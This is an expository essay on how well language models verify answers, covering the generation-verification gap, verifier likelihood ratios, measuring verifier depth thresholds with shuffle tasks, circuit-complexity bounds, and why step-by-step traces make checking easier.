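If checking is easier than solving, a model should be able to improve its results by discarding the answers it judges wrong, but GPT-4 did not improve in an early test. In 2023, Stechly and colleagues gave it graph-colouring problems, which ask for each point in a network to be coloured so that no two linked points match. *Networks of Networks* (Davis, Hanin and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved fewer than 20% of them and did even worse when it critiqued its own answers. Checking a colouring takes only one comparison per link, and no comparison depends on another, so a shallow circuit can do them all at once. A shortage of sequential steps is therefore a poor explanation for this failure.

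Davis and colleagues got a better result with factorisation. They asked GPT-4o to factor products of two three-digit primes, and it succeeded 3.7% of the time. When it judged proposed factors, it accepted 97% of the correct ones and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. They then let GPT-4o make ten attempts per number, used it to verify them, and submitted the first one it accepted. They report that this raised the success rate to 36.6%.

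The 36.6% success rate does not fit the other figures. If each attempt succeeds 3.7% of the time, ten independent attempts include a right answer only 31% of the time, so even a perfect verifier could not have reached 36.6%. With the reported error rates, the system should have succeeded about 21% of the time. Perhaps the attempts were not independent, or the tests used different numbers or prompts. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than the finding that GPT-4o checked factors far better than it found them.

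Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure for such gains. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain after filtering minus the accuracy of all the answers. In their illustration, three of five answers are right, and the verifier accepts three answers, of which two are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers to one question, it follows from the formula for precision that:

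gap = p × (1 − p) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) / (share of answers accepted)

Here p is the share of answers that were initially correct. The gap is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. It shrinks as p approaches 1, because there are few wrong answers to filter out. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement. In the illustration, the relative gap is one sixth.

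Song and colleagues measured both gaps in several families of models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model produced 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the judging methods, even though they could solve some of the questions. With some methods, including a written justification followed by a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap did not. Most models also failed to improve on factual retrieval or on tasks beyond their reasoning and planning abilities. When the researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds.

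Newer models still fail to recognise many of their own correct answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models 86 problems from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers, and had them answer each one eight times. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer to 47 of the problems (54.7%) but picked a correct one for only 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that it achieved 36% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random, and that Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini implies that a random pick would have been right about 35% of the time, so the model did somewhat better than chance.

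Jain also finds that the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap between what it produced and what it selected, and takes this as a sign that the problem grows with ability. This is a small single-author study of two model families, so it is weak evidence for a trend. The absolute gap can also widen while a model recovers the same or a larger share of the possible gain, because a better generator has more correct answers to miss.

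### Using another model as the verifier

Replacing the verifier with a stronger model often helps. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on grade-school maths, using Qwen-2-72B as the verifier raised the accuracy of answers by 21.6 points for a half-billion-parameter model, 5.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.3 for Qwen-2-72B itself. Using the half-billion-parameter model as the verifier lowered the accuracy of stronger models' answers, by 3.1 points for Qwen-2-72B.

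Jain reports the same pattern. A stronger verifier from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse than self-selection. These differences amount to only three and two of the 86 problems, so either could easily be due to chance. Kwok and colleagues, however, found that a weaker verifier helped. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. The record of an agent's work includes error messages and command output, which may let a weaker model spot failures that it could not have avoided itself.

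A verifier stronger than the generator can still accept flawed work. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs by GPT-OSS, a considerably weaker model. The proofs addressed two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and all of them contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven. The paper reports its accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 correct rejections out of 48 is 85.4%.

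Since no proof was correct, this accuracy is the true negative rate, and every acceptance was a mistake. If GPT-5 accepted all correct proofs, its likelihood ratio would be about 7, which would be useful when half of the proofs are correct but not when one in a hundred is. The sample covers only two problems, and the proofs came from methods that produce many candidates and select the best, which may favour convincing mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5 a correct solution and, separately, taking the majority of five judgments, but neither solved the problem. A verifier given a correct solution does not have to find one, so the difficulty was probably in checking the argument GPT-OSS had written.

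The same paper reports enough data to calculate likelihood ratios for several verifiers. The test used solutions to 19 hard competition problems, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones. In a balanced set, the likelihood ratio equals the precision divided by one minus the precision. The table gives approximate rates calculated from Mahdavi and colleagues' results, where each verdict is the majority of five judgments.

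| Verifier | Instructions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 75% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Proof grading | 67% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Strict proof grading | 16% | 8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B after extra training | Proof grading | 17% | 10% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Proof grading | 66% | 31% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proof grading | 50% | 8% | 6.2 |

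A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so some of the "correct" solutions that were rejected may have deserved rejection for faulty reasoning. Stricter instructions made Qwen3-30B reject far more solutions, both correct and incorrect, but hardly improved its ability to tell them apart. GPT-OSS-120B did much better, even though it had written some of the solutions.

Instructions mattered much more on proofs that human experts had graded. Qwen3-30B had a precision of 18% with the general instructions and 58% with the strict ones. Both figures come from the same proofs, so the change in odds means that the strict instructions raised the likelihood ratio about sixfold. Extra training on graded proofs also raised precision on the expert-graded proofs, from 23% to 54%, but on the competition problems precision rose only from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. Mahdavi and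 colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to recognise how bad proofs are written, for example with missing justifications, more than to check the mathematics.

They also show how a test can overstate a verifier's ability. For a collection of 292 graded proofs, they wrote a crude rule that predicted a proof was right if it contained a line of three dashes and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle", and wrong otherwise. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs used dashes to separate sections. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. A small classifier trained on the text of earlier examples reached 75%. High accuracy on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has checked the proofs.

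### How much finer scores improve a verifier

The most favourable results come from the probability-weighted scores of Kwok and colleagues. On Terminal-Bench V2, their system recovered 38% of the gain available from perfect selection among the five attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, choosing among attempts by three different models raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, or 25% of the available gain. These shares are about as large as those Jain's models recovered by judging themselves, though the tasks are very different. To get these results, the system used finer scores and 24 evaluations for each comparison between two attempts, eight on each of three criteria.

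Kwok and colleagues also varied the three components one at a time, using pairs of successful and failed runs from Terminal-Bench. They apparently averaged each score over 16 evaluations when they measured the 4.4-point gain from using twenty score levels. With twenty levels, a single evaluation ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly and an average of 16 ranked 77.5% correctly. The three criteria were whether the run met the requirements, produced the right output and showed signs of error. Each criterion alone ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, and all three together ranked 78.3% correctly. The three gains can't be added together because they start from different baselines, but finer scores account for only part of the improvement.

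Part of the gain from finer scores also comes from how the experiment counts ties. A pair counts as correct only if the successful run scores strictly higher, so ties count as failures. When GPT-5.5 gave whole-number scores once per pair, it ranked 74.9% of pairs correctly and tied 10.9%. Tossing a coin for each tie would have brought the total to about 80.4%. Kwok and colleagues got 80.1% by passing GPT-5.5's reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computing a finer score from its probabilities. With 16 evaluations, the figures would be 81.6% for the coin and 81.2% for the finer score, so in this test the finer scores did no better than random tie-breaking.

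In another example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The correct attempt compared the new output with the original, while the failed attempt made its comparison on an altered copy of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this flaw but described it as minor. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and gave equal scores 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have made it right 56 times on average. The probability-weighted score was right 69 times with five levels and 77 times with twenty, so the probabilities contained information that the whole-number score had lost.

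Kwok and colleagues' results on competition maths are better evidence that simple verification can work. On AIME problems, the generator alone was right 71.5% of the time. Using an ordinary judge to score each answer once and select among them raised this to 83.3%, and the full system reached 90.0%. On problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, the figures were 52.0%, 63.5% and 73.3%. In both cases, more than half of the improvement came from scoring each answer once. These results are much more encouraging than Jain's, although both used AIME problems. The generators differed, and how much a verifier helps depends heavily on which mistakes the generator makes.

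### Limited computation or shared mistakes

Most of these error rates could result either from too little computation or from mistakes that the generator and verifier share. Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers reject more correct answers to hard questions. This could happen because hard questions need longer calculations and the verifier runs out of steps, or because the verifier has enough steps but lacks the right idea. Both explanations also fit the difficulty of catching strong generators' errors and the gap that Jain measured. Shared mistakes are especially likely when a model checks its own answers.

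Comparing immediate verdicts with reasoned ones is closer to a test of computation. Song and colleagues found that some medium-sized models gained nothing from their own immediate verdicts, whereas verdicts with reasoning always helped medium-sized and large models. But this advantage depended on how they used the verdicts. When they kept only the highest-scoring answers, Qwen-2-72B's grade-school maths answers improved by 2.4 points with immediate verdicts and 2.3 with reasoned ones. In both cases the verifier could read the generator's solution, so much of the sequential work was already written out.

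Longer reasoning also accompanied better judgments in Mahdavi and colleagues' test on competition problems. With the same instructions, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 32,500 tokens per judgment and Qwen3-30B wrote about 8,600. GPT-OSS-120B judged better, but it is also a larger and stronger model, so the number of tokens may not be the cause. When GPT-OSS-120B was tested with different sets of instructions, the two sets that led to more than 30,000 tokens gave a precision of about 86%, compared with 82% to 83% for three sets that led to between 20,000 and 22,000. This difference is consistent with a computational limit, but the instructions also differed in content, which could have affected precision.

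Other results are hard to explain by computation. On the proofs that experts had graded, Qwen3-30B used about 8,500 to 8,600 tokens with both the general and the strict instructions, yet its likelihood ratio was six times as high with the strict ones. The strict instructions probably helped by specifying which standard of proof to apply. Davis and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on a large multiple-choice exam, using a judge to choose among three answers. Accuracy rose by more than eight points in abstract algebra, formal logic and high-school maths, but it hardly changed in world religions and geography. Questions of fact need few steps that depend on one another. A model that doesn't know a fact when it answers cannot supply it when it judges, and it may find the same wrong option plausible both times.

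Averaging repeated evaluations can remove a verifier's random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one corrected the ranking of only about three pairs in a hundred, and more than a fifth of the pairs were still ranked wrongly. They attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples. A fixed computational limit would cause the same kind of persistent error.

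None of these experiments varied only the number of dependent steps. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by the share of answers that models get wrong, so a long calculation, an obscure fact and a trick question can count as equally hard.

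## How to measure the difficulty at which a verifier fails

A tester can find the depth at which a verifier fails by lengthening the chain of dependent steps while keeping everything else the same, including the type of mistake in the wrong answers. The verifier's complexity threshold is the depth beyond which its accuracy falls below a stated level. Researchers have mostly used this design to measure how well models solve problems, but it works for verifiers too.

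### A worked example with invented numbers

The card problem suits this test because the tester can set its depth, which is the number of shuffles. At each depth, the tester draws lists of random even shuffles, and a short program works out the final order of the cards. Half of the claims give the true order and half give a wrong one. The wrong orders should be close to the true one, but they should also be orders that even shuffles can produce. Swapping two cards in the true order breaks this second rule, so a verifier could reject the result without following the cards. The closest wrong order that meets both requirements keeps two cards in the right places and rotates the other three. Because the shuffles are random, right and wrong claims are spread evenly over the same 60 orders, so a verifier cannot tell them apart from the claimed order alone.

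The verifier judges each claim in a separate call, with the same instructions and token budget at every depth. In some calls it will run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, probably more often at greater depths, so leaving those calls out would make the verifier look better than it is. When testing how well a model solves problems, He and colleagues cut off its chain of thought after a set number of tokens and made it answer at once. A verifier that reaches its token limit can be made to give a verdict in the same way.

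The tester then plots the share of correct claims rejected and the share of wrong claims accepted, both against depth. Both curves are needed because one verifier may fail by rejecting nearly everything and another by accepting nearly everything. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, combines them into one number. It is 50% exactly when the likelihood ratio is 1.

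The table shows invented results for a verifier that judged 200 right and 200 wrong claims at each depth.

| Shuffles | Right claims rejected | Wrong claims accepted | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 3% | 97.5% | 33 |
| 8 | 6% | 8% | 93% | 12 |
| 16 | 15% | 22% | 81.5% | 3.9 |
| 32 | 30% | 42% | 64% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 41% | 54% | 52.5% | 1.1 |

Suppose the chosen level is 75%. Balanced accuracy crosses it between 16 and 32 shuffles. Linear interpolation on a logarithmic depth scale puts the crossing at about 21 shuffles.

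A bootstrap gives the confidence interval. At each depth, the tester randomly draws 200 of the recorded verdicts on right claims and 200 of those on wrong claims, allowing repeats, then finds the crossing again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossings would run from about 18 to 23. With only 20 claims of each kind per depth, the interval would be about 14 to 30, nearly the whole gap between the two measured points. Neither interval includes the error from assuming a straight line between those points, so a second round at 18, 20, 22 and 24 shuffles would be worthwhile.

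The 75% level is a convention, but it has a simple meaning for a verifier that solves each problem itself and compares answers. If the verifier's wrong answers almost never match the claim, its balanced accuracy is about 75% at the depth where it solves half of the problems.

Some users need a stricter threshold than 75% balanced accuracy. If half of the candidates are correct and a user wants 90% precision, the verifier's likelihood ratio must be at least 9. The invented verifier's ratio drops below 9 at about nine shuffles, less than half the depth at which its balanced accuracy falls to 75%.

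A longer list also makes the prompt longer, which may hurt accuracy by itself. The test therefore needs a control task whose prompt also grows but whose answer doesn't depend on a chain of steps. He and colleagues had models count marked items in a text that grew with the length of the list. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 99% at the shortest length and 97% at the longest. Over the same range, its accuracy on the shuffle problem, worded as rotations of an object, fell from 62% to 4%.

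### How deep trained networks get

He and colleagues trained small networks on the shuffle problem and tested them without a chain of thought. Two-layer networks collapsed at 16 shuffles and four-layer networks at 64, while eight-layer networks were still right 89% of the time at 64. The researchers also measured how far into a list each network could follow the order with at least 90% accuracy at every position. This limit was about 8 shuffles for two layers, 30 for four and 110 for eight, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled it.

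Three points are too few to predict the limit of a commercial model, and these networks had unusually favourable training. They learned only this task, and their training gave them the correct order so far at every position in the list. Networks trained on only the final answer never did better than guessing, even on lists of eight. Four-layer networks also failed when their chain recorded the order only after every second shuffle, although with better supervision the same number of layers could follow about 30 shuffles in one pass. A measured threshold therefore depends on the network's training as well as its depth.

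The open reasoning models did much worse. He et al. gave four sizes of Qwen3 the problem in words, with a table of where each rotation leads, and tested 200 lists at each length. With four rotations, accuracy rose from 12% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 62% for the 32-billion-parameter one. With 16, no model exceeded 4%. Chains of thought were limited to 2,048 tokens and helped only from 512 tokens up, so with a larger limit, accuracy would probably have collapsed only on longer lists.

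Two variants of the problem used different tables of rotations, chosen so that a shallow circuit can work out their combined effect. He and colleagues expected the models to keep most of their accuracy on these variants without a chain, but it fell to roughly the level of guessing. With a chain, accuracy dropped with length about as fast as on the original problem. In every case, the models stepped through the list instead of using the shortcut. A verifier is therefore limited by the depth of the method it actually uses, which can be much greater than the depth of the shallowest method available.

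These results are for solving, and the threshold for verifying can be different. Suppose a verifier solved each problem itself and compared answers. If it matched Qwen3-32B's 29% success rate on eight rotations and its mistakes were spread evenly over the 59 wrong positions, its balanced accuracy would be 64%. The invented verifier has the same balanced accuracy at 32 shuffles, but its likelihood ratio is 1.7, while this verifier's would be about 24.

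### Different tasks, different thresholds

The same model can have very different limits on different tasks. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave five models problems of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 at each depth. In one family of problems, the model updated seven variables according to a list of operations. In another, it tracked objects on a three-by-three grid through rotations and swaps. In the last, ten parties formed alliances and rivalries, and each new link could change several others.

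Chapra and colleagues summarise each curve with one number p, the chance that the model gets a single step right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting N steps right is p^N, and accuracy falls to a level s at this depth:

depth = ln(s) / ln(p)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, p was 0.987 on the variables, 0.929 on the grid and 0.863 on the alliances. According to the formula, accuracy falls to 50% at depths of about 53, 9 and 5 steps. When p is close to 1, a change of 0.01 in p therefore changes this depth a great deal.

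The fit is rough, however. On the alliances, the formula predicts 48% accuracy at five steps, but the measured accuracy was 35%. On the grid, it predicts 69% at five steps and 3% at 50, but the measured values were 58% and 10%. It is safer to read a threshold from the measured points and use the formula only as a summary. Even the measured accuracy can be too high, since 14.5% of the correct answers in the benchmark came after a mistake in an earlier step.

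### Why theory cannot supply the threshold

A theorem that gave the limit for any network would save all this testing. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, considers one that Chen, Peng and Wu proved without relying on unproved assumptions. A transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence in one pass if:

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the prompt length. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and for this model the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Kurtulush calculates that the inequality holds only when the prompt has at least about 10^(10^34) tokens. Prompts in ordinary benchmarks have hundreds or thousands, so the theorem does not show whether the model succeeds or fails on them. The results about shallow circuits also leave this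 open.

Other calculations give an upper bound on how much a network can compute before it writes anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between interpretable points, which for an ordinary language model are its tokens. More exactly, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network between those points and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

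One unit of depth is an operation on two numbers, such as an addition, or a simple function of one number. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n units, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. A toy network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer multiplies and applies a function, which takes 2 units. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes 3.

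Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of the circuit that follows the network's own design, which is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum prompt length, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model. The researchers also published a program that takes seconds instead of hours but gives bounds about 28% higher. It gave 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters that uses about 11 billion of them for each token, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

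If the shortest check of a claim takes more than 11,662 of these operations in sequence, the largest Gemma model cannot do the check in one pass. But the model may also fail on a claim that needs only 50 steps, because the bound counts additions and multiplications, and following one shuffle may take many of them. Training also may not have arranged the operations in a way that helps with the task. The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu proves failure only at extreme lengths, and the bound rules out only very large computations, so practical thresholds have to be measured.

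### Lessons from an earlier dispute

Some ways a depth test can go wrong became clear in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Sikka and Sikka cite, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. It took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Towers of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail with eight, which takes 255. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

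In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment partly measured how long an answer the models would write. At ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks no longer fits into 64,000. The collapse came well below 13 disks, so this hard limit cannot explain it. But Lawsen points to outputs in which a model cut off its list of moves to keep the answer short. When he asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This shows that the models could write down the method, but not that they could carry out 255 moves without a slip. Slips also become more likely as answers get longer. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999 writes 10,000 tokens without an error only 37%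 of the time.

Lawsen's other main objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat and certain combinations may never be left together. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study counted failures at these sizes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and repeats the test on solvable cases only. The mistake invalidates the results for six or more pairs but not the collapse itself, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

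River Crossing is also a poor measure of serial depth because a larger puzzle needs more search as well as more steps. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), n pairs and a boat have 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements, including the forbidden ones, so each extra pair multiplies the number by four. Search alone can't explain the early failure, since the three-pair puzzle is tiny compared with the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

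The Towers of Hanoi would not suit a test of verifiers either. If each move in a proposed solution names the disk it moves, each disk's position at any step is where its latest move put it. A shallow circuit can compute all these positions in parallel and check every move against them, so a model that cannot write a 255-move solution might still be able to check one. The card problem has no known shortcut of this kind.

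### Why the verifier cannot simply report its limit

A verifier may not know whether a claim is too deep for it, so we can't rely on asking it, though that would be much easier than measuring where it fails. It could count the shuffles in a list, but it may not have learned in training how many it can follow. If Lawsen is right that the models stopped writing long before they reached their token limits, they misjudged even a simple limit of their own.

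In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested a related kind of self-knowledge. An automated system that enforces rules has to decide which conditions a fixed procedure can settle, such as whether a firm sent a notice within three days, and which need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. Four models from three companies classified 832 conditions from six collections, producing about 22,000 labels across several versions of the instructions and the wording.

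Rhodes measures agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o classified only 1% of the judgment conditions in the regulations as checkable by a fixed procedure, but 71% of those in a credit agent's rules. A newer reasoning model, added later, did so for 92% of the judgment conditions in the credit agent's rules.

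Requiring all four models to agree helped only where their mistakes differed. When all four said a fixed procedure could do the check, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations and 83% of the time on the 73 conditions for the credit agent. Calling all 73 conditions checkable would have been right 67% of the time.

The main limit of this evidence is that Rhodes did not vary serial depth. The study shows that models can be confidently wrong about which checks are suitable, so it is risky to rely on their estimates of their own depth limits, but it doesn't measure how wrong those estimates would be. In addition, a language model supplied the reference answers for the regulations, although agreement was also low on 53 rules that a person had labelled. The 71% and 92% for the credit agent come from only 24 conditions.

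### What a threshold depends on

A threshold applies only to one model version with one token budget on one family of tasks. Replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on four rotations fivefold, and most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their thresholds are a poor guide to the newest systems. Tools can change a threshold even more. A verifier that can run code could use a short program to process the whole list of shuffles, which would almost eliminate its threshold on cards. Running code might not help it check an argument that can't be turned into a program.

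Good results on standard benchmarks do not show that the threshold is high. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that existing benchmarks contain problems of only limited complexity. When they tested reasoning models on more complex problems that they had generated, performance dropped abruptly.

Some evidence suggests that depth matters for ordinary questions as well as puzzles. Kurtulush sorted grade-school maths problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. When Qwen-2.5-32B had only 32 tokens to answer, it solved 54% of the problems with one calculation and 18% of those with four to six. With 2,048 tokens and a chain of thought, it solved 98% and 92%. If the longer problems were harder mainly for some other reason, such as obscure wording, accuracy with a chain of thought should have fallen much more. On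 harder maths problems, which Kurtulush sorted by number of equations, a rougher measure, accuracy fell from 46% to 15% without a chain of thought and from 88% to 83% with one.

This supports applying the general pattern to other claims, but not the specific threshold measured on puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning and that less structured subjects may not allow exact checking of each step. The puzzle threshold isn't a safe lower or upper limit for other claims, because a verifier may do better on familiar material, where it has learned shortcuts, or worse where each step requires knowledge or judgment.

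To find the difficulty at which a verifier fails on a particular kind of work, a developer can test it on past claims of that kind that are now known to be right or wrong. The developer would group the claims by the number of dependent steps in the known solution, match right answers with wrong ones that a generator actually produced, and run the verifier with the same model, compute budget and tools as in normal use. A fall in accuracy would show where the verifier stops being useful on that work, but it wouldn't prove that the number of steps is the cause, because the groups will differ in other ways too.

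## Why written-out steps are easier to check than a bare answer

A verifier that fails to track a deck of cards through 64 shuffles may still be nearly perfect at tracking one. If the generator writes down the order of the cards after every shuffle, each check has to cover only one shuffle. Splitting a claim into parts relies on this. With the intermediate results written out, a verifier can check each step against the one before it, run all the checks in parallel, and accept the whole claim only if every step is right.

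### The 64 shuffles with every order written down

Suppose the trace has lines numbered 0 to 64. Line 0 is the starting order, A B C D E, and each later line gives the order after one more shuffle. Line 64 is the claim, C E A D B. To check line i, the verifier applies shuffle i to the order in line i − 1 and compares the result with line i. There are 64 of these checks, plus a quick comparison of line 0 with the problem and line 64 with the claim.

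If every check passes, the claim is right. Line 0 is right and check 1 passed, so line 1 is right. Line 1 is right and check 2 passed, so line 2 is right, and so on to line 64.

No check depends on another's result, because every order they use is already written down. With 60 possible orders and 60 even shuffles, each check is a lookup in a table of 3,600 entries. A single AND gate can then combine the results. A list of 64,000 shuffles would require a thousand times as many checks, but no more sequential steps.

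The table shows what happens when the generator makes a mistake. Shuffles 1 and 3 move the first card to third place, and shuffle 2 moves the third card to the end.

| Line | Right order | Order in the trace | Follows from the line before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B C A D E | B C A D E | Yes |
| 2 | B C D E A | B C E A D | No |
| 3 | C D B E A | C E B A D | Yes |

Line 3 is wrong, but its check passes because the generator correctly applied shuffle 3 to an order that was already wrong. Each check tests only whether a line follows from the previous one, so the one failed check shows where the trace went wrong.

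A rejection is weaker evidence about the answer than an acceptance, because the checks reject a trace in which two mistakes cancel out, even though the final order is right. This happens with real models, including those that Chapra and colleagues tested.

### From cards to other computations

Any computation can have a trace of this kind. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) relies on a well-known result about Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, which says that a constant-depth circuit can take a full record of the machine's memory and internal state and produce the record for the next step. If a trace contains the full record after every step, a shallow circuit can check all the steps in parallel. But such a trace can be very long. A program that runs for a million steps and uses a thousand memory cells would need about a billion symbols.

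A model can write such a trace as its chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises proofs that transformers with a long enough chain can simulate any Turing machine, using the generated tokens to keep track of the machine's state and memory.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, prove a similar result for chains of deduction. They represent a reasoning problem as points joined by arrows. Each point is an intermediate conclusion, and each arrow is a valid inference from one conclusion to another. A proposed chain of points v₀, v₁, …, v_k is correct if v₀ is the starting premise, v_k is the desired conclusion, and an arrow leads from each point to the next.

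Their Theorem C.2 states that checking a proposed chain is in TC0, which means a shallow circuit can do it. The circuit looks up every pair (v_i, v_{i+1}) in the list of arrows at the same time and combines the results with an AND gate. A transformer of fixed depth can in principle do the whole check in one pass, whether the arrows are listed in the prompt or memorised in training.

Finding a chain is harder than checking one, because it requires finding a route through the arrows. Shallow circuits cannot do this unless TC0 contains a class called NL, which most theorists doubt. Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can do it, by joining routes of one arrow into routes of two, then four, and so on. Feng and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that the problem is beyond such circuits.

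In Feng and colleagues' problem, the trace saves the verifier a search. The cards require no search, since only one order can follow each shuffle, so there the trace saves the verifier serial work instead.

The theorem assumes that each inference is a single lookup, which is rarely true of a step in a legal argument or a mathematical proof. It also covers only inferences from one premise. A step that combines several earlier results would have to list them all, and the circuit would then look up the whole combination. Feng and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a training method, but their experiments do not test step-by-step checking. Their verifiers score each whole response by the probability they assign to its text.

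Even when a shallow check exists, a model may not carry it out. Most verifiers in the reliability experiments could read full written solutions, but they still accepted many wrong ones.

### Why splitting a bare claim is not enough

If the generator gives only the final order of the cards, a system might try to make up for the missing trace by splitting the claim itself. One pass produces the sub-claims, many parallel calls judge them in one pass each, and an AND gate combines the verdicts. This procedure is still a shallow circuit, by the reasoning He and colleagues use for any fixed number of passes.

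The proof only requires adding up depths. Say the splitting pass has depth a and each judging pass has depth b. Running m judging passes side by side makes the circuit m times as large at that stage, but its depth there is still b. The AND gate adds 1, so the total depth is:

a + b + 1

As long as m grows no faster than some power of the input length, the whole procedure is shallow and its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. For the cards, if TC0 differs from NC1, the procedure cannot tell right claims from wrong ones on long lists, however many calls it makes within that limit.

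Useful sub-claims are hard to produce. To write down the order after shuffle 32, the splitter has to follow 32 shuffles. If it guesses the 63 missing orders, it will almost never guess them all correctly, so the checks will reject nearly every claim, right or wrong. It could instead try all 60 possible orders after shuffle 32 in parallel, but each one leaves two bare claims to check, each covering 32 shuffles.

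Either the generator or the splitter therefore has to do the serial work. The generator may already have done it and written the steps into the trace. If not, the splitter can work out the orders one by one in its own chain of thought, but it will then have solved the problem itself and could compare its final order with the claim. The steps are still useful because other verifiers can check them.

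The system can also spread the work over several rounds of calls, combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs until one is left after six rounds. This avoids the limit because the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. The rounds still have to run in sequence, and some tasks, such as repeated squaring, have no known shortcut of this kind.

The limit applies as the list grows, so a fixed number of rounds may still be enough for a list of a given length. If one call can combine eight shuffles, two rounds can handle 64 and three can handle 512. Splitting can therefore let a system handle longer lists even without written-out steps, but with a fixed number of rounds there is still a maximum length.

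### Weak verifiers and strong provers

Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and access to random numbers questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

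IP is the class of problems for which such a verifier can work in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE). A fast verifier can therefore check the result of a computation whose full trace would be too long to read.

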